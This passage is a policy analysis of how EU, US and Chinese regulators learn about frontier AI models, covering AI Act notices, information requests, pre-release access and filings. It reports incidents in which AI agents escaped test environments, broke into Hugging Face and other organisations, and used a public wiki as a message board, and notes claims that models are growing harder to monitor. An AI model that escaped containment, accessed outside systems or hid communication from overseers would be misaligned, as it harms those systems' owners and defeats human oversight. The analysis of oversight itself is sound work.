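The Commission can also fine a developer for a false, incomplete or misleading answer. Before it issues an order, it normally holds talks in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. Its powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model apply to the model's availability in the EU. It is less clear whether its other powers cover models before release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the power to evaluate as covering unreleased models, but lawyers disagree about models still in testing.

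The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, who represents AI companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the "simple request for information" was less simple than its name suggests. The office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties. Cornelißen puts the number of recipients at more than 30 and cites a report that most were companies not yet in informal contact with the office.

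The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later said the questions covered security, outside testing and monitoring of how people use the models, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

The additional questions are the best available sign that officials have used the notices. The AI Office needed to know which companies had models with systemic risk before it could send them the questions. It may have learned their names from the notices, although it could also have identified the largest developers from the news.

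Officials have also started to examine models directly. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Officials can learn much more from such tests than from a compute estimate, but they can run them only after the developer has built the model.

The office's unit responsible for this work had only 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one official for each company that received a request. If the number of models above the threshold reaches Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028, and the unit does not grow, each official will have four or five models to follow, or fewer if developers keep some out of Europe.

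### The July break-in as a test of notification

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

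Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office, but does not give the date of the report. Benifei could still be right that the blog post came first.

The complaint concerns incident reporting more than notification. Under Article 52, a company tells officials that a model has crossed a compute threshold or soon will. Even if OpenAI had correctly notified the Commission of every model involved, officials would not have known that it was about to test hacking agents or how it had isolated them. The public does not know whether OpenAI gave such notices. As with the fertiliser explosion in West, Texas, a correct filing would probably not have prevented the accident.

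A notice could have helped indirectly by prompting someone to ask about containment, as the AI Office did in August, but in July the Commission had no power to require an answer. The next escape from a test environment will be a fairer measure of whether officials follow up on notices.

Several other cases came to light in the months that followed, but none of them through an Article 52 notice.

| Incident | How it came to light | Delay |
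|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents used RubyGems, a software registry, in May | Outside researchers published their findings in September | About four months |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July | OpenAI disclosed it publicly and reported it to the AI Office | Date of the report not public |
| OpenAI agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Its leaders had reportedly known for weeks |
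| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian health-statistics portal | OpenAI emailed a general government inbox | A month after discovery |
| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test | Google confirmed it when a newspaper asked for comment | Nearly two months |
| Anthropic's Claude gained access to three organisations during testing | Anthropic disclosed it | Not known |

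The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that the RubyGems registry had to turn away new users for four days in mid-May and delete over 500 malicious files. OpenAI said its agents had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to gather public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed an incident report. Accounts of the Graz case conflict. Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed receiving a report, but Euractiv writes that OpenAI did not send one.

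OpenAI may not have been obliged to report any of these incidents. The AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that the definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to property. The Hugging Face break-in arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report this break-in, but that future ones may fall outside the definition.

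American state laws have the same weakness. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require a report within 72 hours. All three states define these incidents narrowly, so a developer can reasonably decide that the deadline does not apply. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definitions.

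As far as the public can tell, the most the Commission has learned from notices is which developers have very large models. Its knowledge of how those models behave in testing came from company disclosures, journalists and outside researchers.

### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the office had judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In November a Commission spokesperson described further questions, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder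 to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Any investigation will have to deal with the act's research exemption, because the incidents happened during testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the act is product legislation designed around placing things on the market, so it is hard to interpret how it applies to unreleased models. The Commission's reported theory is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the EU courts accept this theory, officials will be able to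 supervise a model after receiving early notice of it; otherwise, they may know about it for months before they can act.

A recall would also be poorly suited to an accident in a laboratory. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, points out that a developer can say it has shut down the model involved and is using another. He suggests that regulators specify what they could require instead, such as cutting off internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. That would address the cause more directly than removing a finished product from sale.

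### Access before release in the United States

The United States has no federal duty to notify before training, since President Trump revoked the old reporting requirement. A June 2026 executive order instead called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

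Thirty days is the upper limit, so a developer could presumably offer less. In the earlier example of a 70-day training run, the developer would already have spent its $54 million. Officials could still persuade it to add safeguards, limit who gets access or delay the release, but they would be too late to question the training. They can, however, test the finished model, which is a large advantage over officials in Brussels, who receive a compute estimate.

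On 12 June, the Commerce Department went beyond requests and used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

A developer that has watched the government force a competitor to withdraw two models is unlikely to turn down a voluntary review, which is why Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice. That seems a fair description of the pressure on developers, but a proper licensing law would also specify what standard they must meet, how long the decision will take and how to appeal.

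Much of that was unclear while officials were drafting the framework. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed open questions about the review process, which models count as frontier models, and whether the scheme was really voluntary. In early November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore cannot count how many models officials have examined or how many developers changed something as a result.

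Fischer and Presta report that in late September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. The accord is a promise by the companies and does not create a legal duty to notify.

### China's filing before public service

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to file with the cyberspace authorities before opening a generative AI service to the public if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. These providers must also carry out a security assessment. The measures do not cover models that are not offered to the public in China, so a developer can train a model of any size without filing under them.

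The measures refer to older rules on algorithms, which allow a provider to file up to ten working days after its service starts. In practice, however, officials expect providers of generative AI to finish the process before launch.

A national technical standard shows what regulators look for. The provider must write at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it ought to answer. The risks covered include political content that the state forbids, discrimination, and violations of privacy or commercial rights. A model could pass even if it had dangerous abilities that none of the questions tested.

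The standard also affects how developers build models. Before collecting data from a source, a developer must check it and reject it if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful. No official sees the model at that stage, but a developer that ignores the rule risks failing the assessment later, after paying for the training. A late review can therefore influence early decisions if the developer knows the standard in advance and cannot launch without passing. Neither the EU notice nor the American framework gives developers such a specific standard.

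Unlike the EU and the United States, China publishes counts of its filings. The Cyberspace Administration of China announced that 302 generative AI services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, or about 20 a month. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. In 2024 local offices also registered 105 applications that relied on a model already on file, which spares officials from assessing the same model repeatedly. The announcements list the services that completed the filing but omit how many failed or gave up, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the review stopped a launch.

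| | EU notice | US access | Chinese filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials hear | Before or during training, if the developer notifies on time | Up to 30 days before release | Before public service |
| Compulsory? | Yes | Officially no | Yes, for services that could influence the public |
| What they receive | Mainly evidence of training compute | Access to the model | Security assessment and test results |
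| If they do not respond | Training continues | The law does not prevent release | The service waits, in practice |
| Public count | None found | None | 346 services by March 2025 |

Of the three, only the EU can receive notice of a model before it exists, but its officials learn the least about it. American and Chinese officials can examine a model or its test results and have a practical way to delay its launch, but by then the developer has already paid for training. The EU could make better use of its early notice by asking for a second one with test results before release, much as the Joint Research Centre has proposed.

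### Notices about work inside laboratories

A notice tied to a training run can also leave out changes in how a laboratory works. If AI models take over much of the research, a developer may improve its models faster without a larger training run to announce. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has therefore proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Anthropic's proposed capability trigger includes a similar measure.

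Such a disclosure would need a unit of measurement. A company might report that AI wrote nearly all its code, although people chose every experiment. Another might report a smaller share, even though its AI decided which experiments to run. The second company has handed more of the important work to AI, but it would rank lower under a law that counted lines of code. It would be better to ask companies concrete questions, such as how much computing power AI agents use for research, which decisions they can take without approval, and who can stop them.

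Timing would also be a problem. If companies reported every three months, a laboratory could start a 70-day training run the day after one report and finish it three weeks before the next. Periodic reports could show officials how a laboratory's work is changing, but officials would need separate notices for large runs and for major changes, such as letting agents start experiments without human approval.

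Notices could expose secrets, which is a serious objection to requiring them. A detailed account of how a laboratory automates its research would be valuable to competitors and foreign governments, and a regulator that collected several would be an obvious target for hackers. The law could reduce this risk by requiring laboratories to report totals and safeguards but not research methods, and by having officials read the most sensitive documents at the laboratory. But if officials publish nothing, as with the American framework, the public cannot tell whether anyone reads the reports.

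The burden depends on how many companies and events the duty covers. A quarterly form would be little work for a large laboratory, but David Sacks' objection about smaller competitors would apply if the duty covered everyone above a low compute threshold. Requiring a notice before every safety test would be impractical, because laboratories test their models constantly. Lawmakers could require notice only for tests where the developer has weakened a model's safeguards or where agents might be able to reach outside systems.

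Checking the answers may be the government's hardest problem. In an open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk, signatories including three research and advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties already depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify compute use and test results. Benifei likewise told Soares that the AI Office needs political backing, resources and technical expertise. Officials can compare a compute estimate with invoices for chips, but to check how much of the research an AI did, they would need the laboratory's own logs and people who could interpret them.

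The July break-in shows why those people matter. If OpenAI had been required to announce its cybersecurity tests in advance and describe how it isolated the agents, it would presumably have told officials in good faith that the environment was secure. They would have learned otherwise only if someone had tried to break out of it first.
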